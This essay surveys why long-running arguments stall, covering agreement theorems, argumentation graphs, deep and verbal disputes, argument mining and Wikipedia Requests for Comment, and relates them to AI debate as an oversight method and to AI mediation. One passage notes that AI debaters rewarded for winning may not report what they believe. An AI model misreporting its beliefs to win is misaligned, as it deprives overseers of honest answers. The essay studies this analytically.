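# Why long-running arguments stall, and what this means for AI debate and AI mediation

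## What it means for an argument to stall

An argument stalls when the people having it stop changing their positions without reaching a decision, whether they keep arguing or drop it. Scholars of family communication, political theory and philosophy have studied such arguments for decades, mostly separately, and computer scientists now extract the structure of long online arguments automatically. The subject is relevant to AI systems that argue against each other so that a person can check their answers, and to AI systems that help people who disagree.

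### A dispute about library fines

In an invented example, Ines and Tom sit on the committee of a small public library that charges 20 pence a day for overdue books. Ines proposes scrapping the fine because it keeps poorer families away. Tom answers that fines bring books back on time. Ines replies that the reminder emails do that, since most late books come back within a week of the first email. So far, each turn has added a new reason, and Ines's reply directly addresses Tom's.

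Then Tom says that people return books because lateness costs them money, which restates his earlier reason. Ines describes a mother of three who owed £14 and stopped coming. The story is new, but it illustrates the reason she began with. In the sixth turn, Tom complains that nobody consulted the staff about the last change of rules. Ines says that the staff discussed it in March, and Tom says that the weekend staff were away. These three turns are about another subject. Ines then returns to the families whom fines drive away, and Tom returns in the tenth turn to the books that would never come back.

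The argument does not converge, because their stated positions never move closer together, as they would if Tom offered to halve the fine. It has been stalled since the fourth turn, and the stall is also a loop because the same claims and replies return in substance. A loop can last for one evening or for years of a marriage. *A review and integration of research on serial arguments* (Li and Worley, 2023) uses the term "serial arguments" for conflicts that recur on the same topic, within the same relationship, without resolution. In the sixth turn, Tom changes the subject. Schopenhauer called this "diversion" and listed it among the tricks of a debater who is losing, though Tom may simply have been annoyed about the staff.

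Neither of them looks for a crux, a sub-question whose answer would change a disputant's view of the main question. Ines comes close in her second turn, which raises the question of whether books come back as promptly when there is no fine. That question is a crux for both if Ines would change her mind and keep the fine after learning that they don't, and Tom would change his and drop it after learning that they do.

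### Five endings

Tom and Ines could agree on no fine, the old fine or something in between. They could settle into a lasting disagreement after finding its crux, with both accepting that the decision depends on how promptly books come back but expecting different answers. The chair could give a verdict. The dispute could escalate, with Tom calling Ines naive or Ines asking the council to step in. Or they could abandon the dispute, and the fine would stay at 20 pence by default.

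A dispute reaches closure when it ends with an outcome people act on, whether or not the disputants agree. *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987) likewise defines closure as an outcome rather than a process, and it distinguishes a final resolution from an ending that stops short of resolution or truth. In *Types of Polemics and Types of Polemical Moves*, Dascal observes that a tribunal can decide for one side while the conflict of opinion is "not resolved but merely subdued". He takes his reason from Leibniz, which is that nobody can make another person forget something or attend to it. If the chair rules for Ines, the library stops charging and Tom still expects empty shelves. A committee that must set a rule by spring would count this as a success, and only someone who wanted Tom persuaded would count it as a failure.

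People who still disagree have often made progress if they know the crux of their disagreement. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a method for finding it called double crux. Two people who disagree about a claim A look for another claim B that they also disagree about, where either of them would change their mind about A if they changed their mind about B. Finding B is progress even before they settle it, because they now agree on what A depends on. Ines and Tom, for example, could test their crux by suspending the fine for three months and counting the late books. CFAR's evidence for the method is experience from its workshops, and it offers no controlled trial. It also concedes that a person may have eight reasons for a belief, any five of which would be enough, so refuting one of them wouldn't change the person's mind.

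One side of an argument may also reject the test the other proposes. In Dascal's account, Newton held that repeating his experiment would decide whether white light is a mixture of colours. Hooke replied that his own hypothesis explained the same result just as well, so the experiment was a crux only for Newton.

People who don't share a crux can still reach meta-agreement, which is agreement on what a dispute is about or which considerations count, without agreement on the answer. Niemeyer and Dryzek call this "meta-consensus" and count it among the proper results of good deliberation. List (2002), in *Two Concepts of Agreement*, shows why it matters to a group that has to vote. Suppose Ines most wants to scrap the fine, would next choose to keep it, and least wants to suspend late borrowers' cards. Tom ranks keeping first, suspending second and scrapping third. The chair ranks suspending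 first, scrapping second and keeping third. Then one majority prefers scrapping to keeping, another prefers keeping to suspending, and a third prefers suspending to scrapping, so whichever option the group picks, a majority prefers a different one.

Now suppose all three come to see the question as how large the fine should be, with options of 0, 10 and 20 pence, and each likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Such preferences are called single-peaked. The economist Duncan Black proved that, with an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite then beats or ties with every alternative. If Ines wants 0, the chair 10 and Tom 20, then 10 pence beats both 0 and 20. The committee can decide even though nobody has changed their mind about the best fine. List cites studies in which a consistent majority ranking was likely even when only about three quarters of the voters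 had single-peaked preferences along the same line.

Escalation is nearly always a failure, since it adds a personal quarrel to the one about fines. Abandonment is harder to judge. *Starting and stopping spontaneous family conflicts*, a study of dinner-table arguments in 52 families, found that most conflicts ended without a resolution. These families were not in marked distress, so people can evidently get along without resolving their conflicts. The study also found that the probability of a further conflict move stayed constant as a conflict went on. A family that had traded eight hostile remarks was about as likely to produce a ninth as a family that had traded two was to produce a third, which is not what one would expect if people stopped because they had run out of reasons. Dropping an argument about table manners does little harm, but dropping the one about fines leaves a rule in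 force that nobody has defended successfully.

Agreement can also be a failure. It is false when two people accept the same words but mean different things by them, as Ines and Tom might with "a fair fine". It is forced when one side gives way from fatigue, deference or fear. It is premature whenever a party gives way without a good reason, possibly on the wrong answer. Even sincere agreement may cause problems later. *The consensus paradox*, by Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer, proposes that people who have agreed stop developing new arguments, forget the ones they had, and hesitate to deviate from what has become the norm. Its example is a parliament that bans abortion by consensus because it ascribes human status to the embryo, and later takes up embryo research without examining that premise. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and suggests tests for it. The support it cites is indirect,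 such as Solomon Asch's experiments in which people gave plainly wrong answers after everyone else in the room had done so. *Towards Argument Mining for Social Good*, a computer science paper by Vecchi, Falk and colleagues (2021), similarly holds that a good contribution may settle an issue by stating the differences clearly, while leaving several positions standing.

### How researchers tell the endings apart

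Researchers can seldom observe directly whether a disputant's view has changed, so they count outward signs. The most direct is a declared change of mind, such as the mark that users of one Reddit forum award to a reply that changed their view. Counting declarations misses anyone who changes their mind a week later or without saying so, and it cannot distinguish persuasion from politeness. Having to declare the change in front of an opponent, as Tom would in front of Ines, may also discourage people from doing so.

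On Wikipedia, uninvolved editors close some disputes with a formal statement, which records a verdict or agreement that people then act on. These statements are good evidence that a dispute was closed, but we can learn almost nothing from them about whether anyone was persuaded. Without one, the record looks the same whether the discussion ended in a friendly settlement or in exhaustion. Requests for mediation are a sign of escalation, but only people who know the procedure and still think it worth using make them. The most bitter disputants may leave instead, so a request can even be a hopeful sign.

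Surveys before and after a discussion can detect changes of view that participants don't announce. In a deliberative poll, organisers interview participants confidentially, bring them together for a weekend of group discussion, and then confidentially ask them the same questions again. Privacy removes some of the pressure to conform. List reports that he and three colleagues used such polls to look for meta-agreement. Preferences came closer to being single-peaked in every one of a set of Texan polls on energy provision, and did not become less so in an Australian poll on the monarchy. A survey that asked only for each person's favourite option would have missed this. Before-and-after surveys do not show whether an argument changed people's views, and if so which one, or whether the change came from the other participants or the information supplied. They also need a scheduled event, so they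 don't suit most disputes.

When people abandon an argument, the only sign is silence, so a researcher working from an online archive has to choose how many quiet days count as the end, and that choice affects the result. The dinner-table study avoided this problem by following whole conversations, but that method limits such work to dozens of families. Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era*, note that assessing discussions by hand is slow and expensive, and that raters agree poorly when they must interpret what a speaker meant.

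### What argument mining does

Argument mining is the automatic extraction of claims, reasons and their support or attack relations from text. It could find loops in archives too large for anyone to read. Given the library dispute, a system would first pick out the stretches of text that contain a claim. It would then label each stretch, for example "scrap the fine" as a conclusion and "it keeps poorer families away" as a reason. Next it would link the stretches. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) divides this step into deciding whether two stretches are related and then deciding the type of relation. The system would mark Ines's remark about reminder emails as an attack on Tom's claim that fines bring books back. The result is a graph with claims as points and relations as arrows. Finally, the system would group restatements, so that Tom's second,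 fourth and tenth turns count as one reason given three times.

Conversation is harder to analyse than essays. Vecchi and colleagues give the example of an online exchange over whether the Marvel universe is better than its rival DC. Hardly any contribution there states a claim together with its reason, though readers can still see which replies support and which attack. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026), the main bottleneck was finding where each claim starts and ends, ahead of labelling and linking the claims. The system's best score for detecting links was 51.5 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed links and false ones. Strict scoring may explain part of the difficulty in finding claims. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 46 argumentation tasks, counts a stretch of text as found only if it matches the human annotation exactly,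 and two careful readers could well differ by a few words.

Grouping arguments matters most for studying stalls, because it determines whether a turn counts as repetition or as something new. In *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, Shi and Cocarascu (2026) checked a standard dataset in which people had matched arguments to short "key points". Their annotators judged that only 68% of the arguments matched to a key point shared its reasoning. They also found that nearly half of the key points were redundant. For example, an annotator reduced five key points on mandatory child vaccination to two: that it saves lives and that it spares children preventable disease.

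Putting different reasons under one label makes a count of loops too high, because new reasons look like repetitions, while splitting one reason across several labels makes it too low, because repetitions look new. The exact figures are uncertain because Shi and Cocarascu used a single annotator for each of three topics in the first test, but a language model without special tuning did clearly better than the human labels on both measures, with 86% shared reasoning and about 5% redundancy. The problem may therefore lie more in the older labelled data than in the models, and any published rate of repetition depends on how the reasons were grouped.

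A graph of reasons also leaves out reciprocity, meaning whether participants take up what others have said. *AI and Deliberation*, a review of 171 articles from a 2022 search, found little work on reciprocity and assigned 115 of the articles to rationality, chiefly the structure and content of arguments. Tom's fourth turn gives a good reason, but it stalls the argument because it doesn't address the reminder emails.

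### Two uses of AI

Scalable oversight refers to methods for a weaker supervisor to check the work of a more capable AI system. In one such method, AI debate, two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge decides between them. The judge may be a person or a weaker model, and might not be able to find the answer alone. Training each debater to win is meant to make it expose the other's errors, so that the judge has to assess only the points still in dispute. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Debate can work without the debaters ever agreeing, as long as the exchange lets the judge see which answer is correct.

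A mediator helps disputants find common ground but does not decide for them, so mediation succeeds only if they change their positions or accept an outcome. An AI mediator might restate each side's view, propose a crux, or draft a statement that both could sign. Korre and colleagues survey the related work of facilitation, which includes explaining rules, summarising key points, balancing participation and helping people improve their contributions. They report that stepping in too late risks escalation, while stepping in needlessly can make a discussion more toxic.

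If a judge is deciding between Ines and Tom, Tom's stubbornness does little harm. After three turns the judge knows that the answer depends on how promptly books are returned, and can ask for the lending records. If a mediator is trying to bring them to agreement, the same three turns achieve nothing until both accept that the records matter. Findings about how rarely people change their minds in an argument therefore matter much more for AI mediation than for AI debate. For debate, the useful evidence is whether an onlooker can pick the right side when the two sides never converge. Figures on how often third parties close disputes don't show this, because a dispute can be closed on the wrong answer. Premature agreement is a problem for both uses, because a mediator may get Tom to sign something he doesn't agree with, and two debating models that settle too early leave the judge with nothing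 to compare.

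## Theories of when honest disputants should agree

Ines and Tom could both be honest, clever and well-meaning and still argue about fines all evening. Economists have proved that certain idealised people would have to end up agreeing. Real people seldom satisfy the conditions of these proofs, and each condition that fails is a possible cause of a stall. Logicians and philosophers have described other causes, including arguments that block each other, disputants who never change their position, differences in basic outlook and confusion over words.

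### Aumann's theorem

The oldest of these results is about estimates of probability. A person's prior is the probability they give to each possible state of the world before receiving any private information, and their posterior is their estimate afterwards. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end. Two people who trust each other make their estimates common knowledge by telling each other what they are. They may have based the estimates on quite different evidence, and they need not reveal any of it.

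The proof starts with all the states of the world that common knowledge leaves open. Ines's private information divides them into groups, and she knows which group contains the true state. If her estimate is common knowledge, it must be the same in every group, say 70%, because otherwise there would be room for doubt about what she thinks. The event's probability over all the groups together is then also 70%. Tom's information divides the same states into different groups, but by the same reasoning his estimate must equal the probability over all of them, so it is 70% too.

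Common knowledge requires much more than each person knowing the other's estimate. Aumann shows this with an example of four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4, in which the true state is 1. A can tell only whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two, and B can tell only whether it is 4. So A knows that it is 1 or 2, and B knows that it is 1, 2 or 3. Both estimate the probability that the state is 1 or 4, which A puts at 1/2 and B at 1/3. Each can work out the other's figure. But B thinks the state might be 3, in which case A would not know whether B's figure was 1/3 or 1. The estimates are therefore not common knowledge, so they can remain different.

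### Agreement by taking turns

People who announce their estimates may still differ after one exchange. In another of Aumann's examples, two people toss the same coin in private. Neither knows the coin's bias or how many tosses the other gets. Someone who sees one head and no tails should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and so should someone who sees three heads and one tail. If A announces 2/3 and B announces 1/3, neither can tell how much evidence the other's estimate is based on. They need to revise their estimates, announce them again and see how the other responds.

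Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that this process always ends in agreement if the two share a prior and each could have learned only finitely many things. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives an example with nine equally likely states. A knows which of the groups {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9} contains the true state, and B knows which of {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9} contains it. The true state is 1, and both are estimating the probability that it is 3 or 4. Liang has both speak at once in each round, but the reasoning is the same if they take turns.

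| Turn | Speaker | Estimate | States that the estimate rules out for any listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 |
| 2 | B | 1/2 | 5, 6 |
| 3 | A | 1/3 | 4 |
| 4 | B | 1/3 | none |

A knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, one of which is in the event, so A first answers 1/3. A would also have answered 1/3 if the state were 4, 5 or 6, but 0 if it were 7, 8 or 9, so the answer rules out only 7, 8 and 9. B already knows that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so B learns nothing from this and answers 1/2. B's answer rules out 5 and 6, because B would have answered 0 in either state.

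A then says 1/3 again. If A's group had been {4,5,6}, B's answer would have left only state 4, and A would now have said 1. By repeating 1/3, A shows that the group is {1,2,3}, so B rules out state 4 and lowers the estimate to 1/3. A's second answer is the only one that changes B's mind, even though it looks like stubbornness in a transcript. It is informative because A would have answered differently if A had known something different.

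Repetition can go on for much longer than this. For any number n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis could construct a case in which both sides repeat the same conflicting estimates for n − 1 steps and then agree. Four decades later, in *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023), they proved that any finite sequence of alternating estimates could be the start of a conversation between two perfectly rational people with a common prior. The one restriction is that if someone announces 0 or 1, the other must agree at once. In one of their examples, the two parties say 1/4 four times between them, after which both say 3/4. Each repetition rules out some states in which the speaker would by then have been certain. In another, one party says 3/4 throughout, while the other says 1/4 twice before switching to 3/4.

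So nobody can identify a stall from a bare list of positions. But the theorem shows only that some background would make a given exchange rational, and its proof constructs that background backwards from the last announcement. Real disputants also give reasons, which are evidence of what they know. A reader who sees Tom ignore the reminder emails three times has better grounds for calling the argument a loop than one who sees only that he said "keep the fine" three times.

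Agreement reached in this way need not be correct. In the nine-state example, A and B settle on 1/3 for an event that is false, although 1/3 is the best estimate their combined information allows. People can also agree on an estimate that is worse than their combined information allows. In a second example of Liang's, which amounts to two coin tosses, one person sees the first coin, the other sees the second, and each estimates the probability that the coins match. Both say 1/2, so they agree immediately and have nothing to revise, though either could settle the question by telling the other how their coin landed.

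Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that such cases are rare, in the sense that they depend on exact coincidences in the prior. If the second coin comes up heads 52% of the time, a person who sees heads on the first coin says 52% and a person who sees tails says 48%, so the figure reveals which side they saw. People who say "probably" or "about half" leave out that information, so the proof doesn't show that these cases are rare in ordinary conversation.

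### How much they have to say

Aaronson (2005) proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two people with a common prior who take turns announcing their estimates will come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages. This refuted his initial conjecture that honest people keep disagreeing because reaching agreement would take far too long. Coming within 25 percentage points with 75% probability takes at most 64 messages, and coming within 10 points with 90% probability takes at most 1,000. The limit does not depend on how much either person knows. If they can send only "high", "medium" or "low", relative to what an uninformed bystander would estimate, they need more messages by a constant factor.

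The proof tracks the average of the squared estimates over all states the prior allows. Better-informed estimates lie further from the middle, which raises this average. As long as the two estimates still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average by more than δε². No estimate can exceed 1, so the average of the squares can't either, and there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

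Aaronson says the world would be remarkably different if any two people could talk about sea-level rise for an hour and, three times out of four, end up within 25 points of each other. Since 64 short messages fit into an hour, lack of time can't be the main reason they don't. The calculations are a more serious obstacle. His procedure lets people with limited computing power imitate perfect reasoners, but its running time grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is 262,144 at the same tolerances (δ = ε = 1/4). He concedes that the procedure is impractical.

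Later work assumes less about the participants. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) considers a doctor and a predictive model that exchange estimates about a series of patients and learn each patient's outcome. It replaces perfect rationality with a form of calibration. Ordinary calibration means that of all the patients to whom someone gives a 70% chance of a disease, 70% turn out to have it. "Conversation calibration" requires this separately for every combination of one's own figure and the other party's latest figure. For example, among the patients for whom the doctor estimates 40% and the model then estimates 70%, 70% must have the disease.

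When both parties meet this condition, they come within ε of each other on all but a fraction δ of cases after at most 1/(δε²) rounds, which matches Aaronson's limit. Their final estimates on those cases are also more accurate than either party's first estimates. If they exchange recommended treatments instead of probabilities, the limit falls to 1/(δε), which is 100 rounds instead of 1,000 when ε and δ are both 10%. Collina and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that makes any model satisfy the condition, but they have to assume that the doctor satisfies it. The guarantee also requires a long run of similar cases with known outcomes, which hospitals and weather services have but a committee that decides about fines once in ten years does not.

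Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists when an agreed estimate is approximately correct as a question that Aaronson's result leaves open. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) study two parties with the same goal who each observe something different before someone acts on what they report. In some of their cases, the two agree immediately on which action is best, but a conversation of k bits could have led to an action worth far more. The agreed action is worth 2^(−k/2) on a scale with a maximum of 1, so if ten bits would have been enough, it is worth about 0.03.

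Such an agreement can break down if the parties keep talking, so Bedaywi and colleagues define lasting agreement as the point after which the agreed action never changes. In some simple cases, the number of steps needed to reach it is proportional to the number of things each party might have observed. With 1,024 possible observations, that means roughly a thousand steps, even though either party could describe its observation completely in ten bits. People who want a good decision can therefore sometimes reach one much faster by sharing their evidence than by trading conclusions until they match.

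### When a premise fails

Critics most often reject the premise of a common prior. Aumann took it from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that people with the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann conceded that his theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree strongly. But he thought the evidence inconclusive, because such people may still suspect each other of systematic errors.

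Different priors about a source's reliability are enough to make people's beliefs diverge. Suppose Ines and Tom both think there is a 50% chance that books come back as promptly without a fine, and a consultant then reports that they do. Ines thinks the consultant is right 90% of the time, whether or not the claim is true, so she moves to 90%. Tom thinks the consultant works for a campaign against fines and is right only 20% of the time, so he treats the report as evidence against the claim and moves to 20%. Both have applied the rules of probability correctly. If Ines had started at 60% and Tom at 40%, they would have ended at about 93% and 14%, each more confident of the view they already leaned towards.

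Psychologists call this belief polarisation and have often cited it as a sign of irrationality. *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) identifies when it can be rational. If the evidence depends only on whether the disputed claim is true, and both people agree on how, rational people must revise their beliefs in the same direction. They can rationally move apart if the evidence also depends on something else they disagree about, such as the honesty of a source. Jern, Chang and Kemp applied this analysis to earlier studies of polarisation and ran a new experiment, in which people tended to revise their beliefs in the direction it predicted. Even when a rational explanation fits a case of polarisation, it may be the wrong one. To tell whether Tom is reasoning well or making excuses, we would need to know what he thought of the consultant before he heard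 the report.

Aaronson points out that a truly common prior would also cover the reliability of every source and the meaning of every ambiguous sentence. Ines and Tom could then differ about the consultant only because one of them had learned something about him, and they would resolve that by talking. A lasting difference must therefore come from different priors. Aaronson argues that if an upbringing or a teacher caused the difference, they had the same prior beforehand and now have posteriors based on different experiences. That leaves only something like their genes, and it is hard to see why anyone should trust an opinion that they would have reversed with different genes. This is a reason for people not to stick to their priors, but it doesn't show how they could recover a common one during a committee meeting.

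Even a common prior does not guarantee agreement if people are unsure about each other. Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his theorem doesn't state. It must be common knowledge what the shared prior is, that both people update it correctly, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, and that they update only on truths. Lederman constructs cases in which one of these is not common knowledge and two people who know each other's estimates still disagree, even though they share a prior, reason correctly and rely only on truths. Jurors at the end of a long trial might be in this position. If one juror thinks another may have misjudged the evidence, the first has no reason to treat the second's estimate as a sound summary of it, even if it is.

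The remaining premise is honesty, and Aaronson offers a way to see how far ordinary arguments are from meeting it. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice tells him she puts it at 90%. If both satisfy the theorem's conditions, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. What he knows may move him a little above or below that, but she has no reason to expect him to stop at 15%. Hardly anyone expects this when they argue, and people who argue for sport, or to win, may not even report what they believe. Two AI models rewarded for winning a debate don't meet the honesty premise, so the agreement theorems give no reason to expect them to converge.

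### Arguments that block each other

The models so far include estimates but not arguments. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a model consisting only of arguments and the attacks between them. Each argument is a point in a graph, and an arrow runs from one to another if the first is a reason to reject the second. Once the arrows are drawn, which arguments a reasonable person may accept depends only on the shape of the graph, not on the arguments' content.

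On the most cautious reading, called grounded, you first accept every argument that nothing attacks. You then reject whatever those arguments attack, accept any argument whose attackers you have all rejected, and continue until nothing changes. Tom argues that the library should keep the fine because it is fair to punctual borrowers, while Ines argues that the library should scrap it because it keeps poorer families away. Their conclusions are incompatible, so each argument attacks the other, and you accept neither because you have no unattacked argument to start from. On a bolder reading, called preferred, you look for the largest sets of arguments that don't conflict and can answer every attack on them. There are two, one containing Tom's argument and one containing Ines's, and this reading gives no reason to choose between them.

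In this model, Ines and Tom could repeat their arguments forever without changing the result, because repetition adds nothing to the graph. A new argument can change it. Suppose the treasurer points out that the library already exempts families on low incomes. This attacks Ines's argument, and nothing attacks the treasurer's point, so the cautious reader accepts that point, rejects Ines's argument and accepts Tom's. The result holds only until someone answers the treasurer. In *Automata for Infinite Argumentation Structures*, Baroni, Cerutti and colleagues (2013) stress that any such graph is a snapshot, since someone may later challenge an argument that nobody has challenged yet.

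A deadlock on one question may also spread to others. García and Simari, in *Defeasible Logic Programming*, describe a programming language that reaches conclusions by weighing arguments, and they test it on a standard puzzle about Richard Nixon. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually aren't. Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, so the program leaves open whether he was a pacifist. The puzzle adds that Nixon lives in Chicago, where people usually have a gun unless they are pacifists. In some systems, the deadlock over his pacifism also prevents a conclusion about the gun. García and Simari designed theirs to avoid this. So whether a committee stuck on one point can still settle the next depends partly on its rules for handling open questions.

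### Stonewalling, quarrels and fatigue

Dung's graphs leave out the people making the arguments. Studies of non-cooperative dialogue include them, and Baroni and colleagues reproduce some of the studies' examples. In stonewalling, one party treats the disputed claim as a premise in every reply. Tom asserts that fines bring books back. When Ines cites a study to the contrary, he replies that fines do bring books back, so the study must be wrong or irrelevant. When she cites the lending records, he says the same about them. No evidence can count against his claim, so the exchange can continue as long as Ines has evidence to offer.

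A quarrel is stonewalling by both sides. One asserts a claim, the other rejects it, and they repeat this until one of them tires and says "perhaps you are right". The other then wins by what the literature calls dialectical fatigue. Under the usual rule for formal dialogues, the proposer of a claim wins if the opponent concedes it, and the opponent wins if the proposer withdraws it. Endless stonewalling therefore has no winner, while a quarrel ends in what this report calls a premature agreement, won by the side with more stamina. Baroni and colleagues note that one might call such an outcome non-rational, and that a rational continuation of the quarrel would never end.

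A quarrel and the nine-state conversation can look alike in a transcript, because people repeat themselves in both. They differ in whether a speaker's answer depends on what the speaker knows. A would have given a different answer in state 4, so B learned something from hearing the old one again. Tom the stonewaller would give the same answer whatever the lending records showed, so Ines learns nothing from hearing it. In a live argument, she can check this by asking Tom what the records would have to show for him to change his mind. If he can't name anything, she has little reason to keep going.

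Designers of formal dialogues usually deal with the problem by banning repetition, which guarantees only that an exchange between two parties ends once they run out of new moves. Baroni and colleagues describe a logical system that does this for the chicken-and-egg question. Each answer is a counterargument to the one before, without end, so the system refuses any argument that relies only on premises already used. The dispute then stops after two arguments, but the system's creators admit that the argumentation itself remains "infinite and unresolved". The ban gives one party the last word, whether or not they are right.

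Such a ban can even keep the disputants from reaching the correct answer. In the nine-state example, A could not announce 1/3 a second time, so B's estimate would stay at 1/2. B could still reach the right answer by taking A's silence to mean that A's estimate had not changed, as Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis suggest. But B would have to know that A was silent because of the rule.

Some loops arise even when nobody is stubborn. Baroni and colleagues describe three parties who each own one item and would prefer either of the others. Each offers a swap to a neighbour, then receives a better offer from the remaining party and withdraws its own so that it can accept. Since all three withdraw at the same moment, no offers are left to accept, and they all make their original offers again. Every party could have its favourite item if the three passed their items round in a circle. None of them can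 see this, because each knows only part of who owns what and nothing about what the others want. A mediator whom all three told about their preferences would see it immediately, and can therefore help without persuading anybody.

### Deep disagreement

Some disputants reason well, listen to each other and still disagree. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985), the philosopher Robert Fogelin held that argument works only against a background of shared beliefs and preferences. People who share enough of these can settle a disagreement by checking facts or inferences. He called a disagreement deep when it comes from a clash between background commitments, and concluded that argument cannot resolve it.

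One of his examples is the use of quotas to make up for past discrimination. Supporters argue that a wronged group has a claim to compensation. Opponents reply that only individuals have such claims, and that a quota wrongs the applicant it excludes. The two sides could agree about the history, the statistics and the likely effects of the policy and still disagree about quotas, because they disagree about what those facts should be used to decide.

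One can identify a deep disagreement by tracing each side's reasons back until they have no more to give, correcting factual errors and inconsistencies along the way. If the dispute survives and the two sides' final reasons contradict each other, it is probably deep. A long or heated dispute need not be deep, since people can quarrel for years over a fact they could look up. The agreement theorems offer little help with deep disagreements because they apply only to probabilities, and a clash over whether groups can have moral claims, for example, might come from different values rather than different priors.

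The main objection is that Fogelin gave up too soon. Andrew Lugg replied in 1986 that people who lack common ground can often create it by setting the disputed principle aside and building on what they do share. On this view, calling a disagreement "deep" describes how far the two sides have got, and nobody can know in advance that they will get no further. Richard Feldman argued in 2005 that a disagreement can be resolved rationally even without common ground, because both sides should suspend judgement if neither can give the other a good reason. Fogelin's defenders can answer that this settles what to believe but not what to do, since a university must either have the quota or not. Suspending judgement would also require each side to treat its most basic commitment as optional, which it finds impossible.

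### Verbal disputes

Other disputes arise entirely from a disagreement about what some expression means. David Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, calls these disputes verbal and takes an example from William James. A squirrel clings to a tree trunk while a man walks round the tree, and the squirrel moves too, so that the trunk is always between them. Some people say that the man goes round the squirrel and others deny it. They agree about where the man and the squirrel are at every moment, and disagree only about whether "going round" something means passing to its north, east, south and west, or passing its front, sides and back.

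His test is to ban the expression and have the parties restate their disagreement in words that they understand in the same way. If they find a sentence that they still disagree about, and it was part of the original dispute, then the dispute was at least partly about something other than the expression. If they find none, it was probably verbal. Ines and Tom could try this with "fair". Ines might say that nobody should lose the use of the library over a debt of £14, and Tom might say that everyone who is equally late should pay the same. If each accepts the other's sentence, they were using one word for two aims, and they can look for a rule that serves both. If Tom thinks that a family with a £14 debt should stop borrowing until it pays, they have found a real disagreement.

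One practical objection is that words can have consequences. If the council has forbidden libraries to impose fines, it matters whether a "late return charge" is a fine. The test still works in this case, because even without the word "fine", the disputants would disagree about what the council's rule permits.

The more serious objection is that some words have no substitutes. Two people who disagree about whether one ought to keep a promise to a dying friend may find that they can't state their disagreement without "ought" or its synonyms. The test would then count their dispute as verbal, although it seems to be a real moral disagreement. Chalmers accepts that there may be such bedrock concepts, and that a dispute about one of them can be real even though it fails the test. So when two people can't restate their dispute without the disputed word, someone still has to judge whether the dispute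 was merely verbal or concerns a bedrock concept.

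## Records of disputes between Wikipedia editors

The theories describe ways an argument could stall, but not how often real arguments do, or why. Wikipedia offers some of the best evidence, because its editors argue in public and the site keeps every comment and edit, with its author and time. Many of these disputes also have a recorded ending, which few other archives of arguments include.

Every Wikipedia article has a talk page where editors discuss changes to it. Zhang (2019), in *Systems for Collective Human Curation of Online Discussion*, describes what editors could do at the time if they failed to agree there about an article's content. Two editors could ask for a third opinion. Disputes with more participants could go to the Dispute Resolution Noticeboard, where volunteers mediate, and harder ones to a committee of experienced mediators. The Arbitration Committee was the last resort.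 At any point, editors could also open a Request for Comment, which invites the whole community to discuss a question.

To open a request for comment, an editor posts a neutral question or proposal on the talk page. A bot lists it publicly and notifies a random selection of interested editors. Discussion runs for 30 days by default. An editor who took no part may then close it with a statement that summarises the arguments and announces a decision. The closer therefore acts as a judge, unlike the noticeboard volunteers, who mediate.

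### Requests that nobody closes

Jane Im, working with Zhang and two others, led a study of the Requests for Comment that editors opened on English Wikipedia between 2011 and 2017. Im (2018) published the 7,316 records in *rfc.sql*. The researchers could work out how 7,087 of the requests ended.

| Ending | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An uninvolved editor closed it with a statement | 4,086 | 57.7% |
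| Someone withdrew it or ended it informally | 672 | 9.5% |
| It went stale, and the bot took it off the list | 2,329 | 32.9% |

About a third of these disputes went stale even though editors had advertised them to the whole community. Some of the stale disputes had not actually stalled. The researchers counted a request as stale whenever the bot removed it from the list, which also happens when everyone agrees but nobody closes the request. They read 40 randomly chosen requests without a formal closure and found an obvious consensus in four, two of which the bot had removed.

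Closed requests took 46 days on average, including 17 days of waiting for a closer after the final comment. Treating two weeks without comments as abandonment would therefore have misclassified many of them.

Six of the ten frequent closers interviewed insisted they were not counting votes, and most said they judged arguments by Wikipedia's policies. A closer can therefore rule against most of the participants without persuading any of them. Closers also said dissatisfied participants sometimes challenged decisions on the closers' personal talk pages. Still, few closures seem to have been undone. An unofficial and probably incomplete list includes 80 closures that editors took to review, about 20 of which were changed.

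### Why they go stale

In 22 of the 40 requests the researchers read, participants had commented on the discussion itself. In 14 of these, the editor who opened the request had caused a problem by asking a vague question, slanting the wording or recruiting supporters. When the question is vague, people answer different versions of it, and whoever closes the discussion then has to work out what they were agreeing or disagreeing about.

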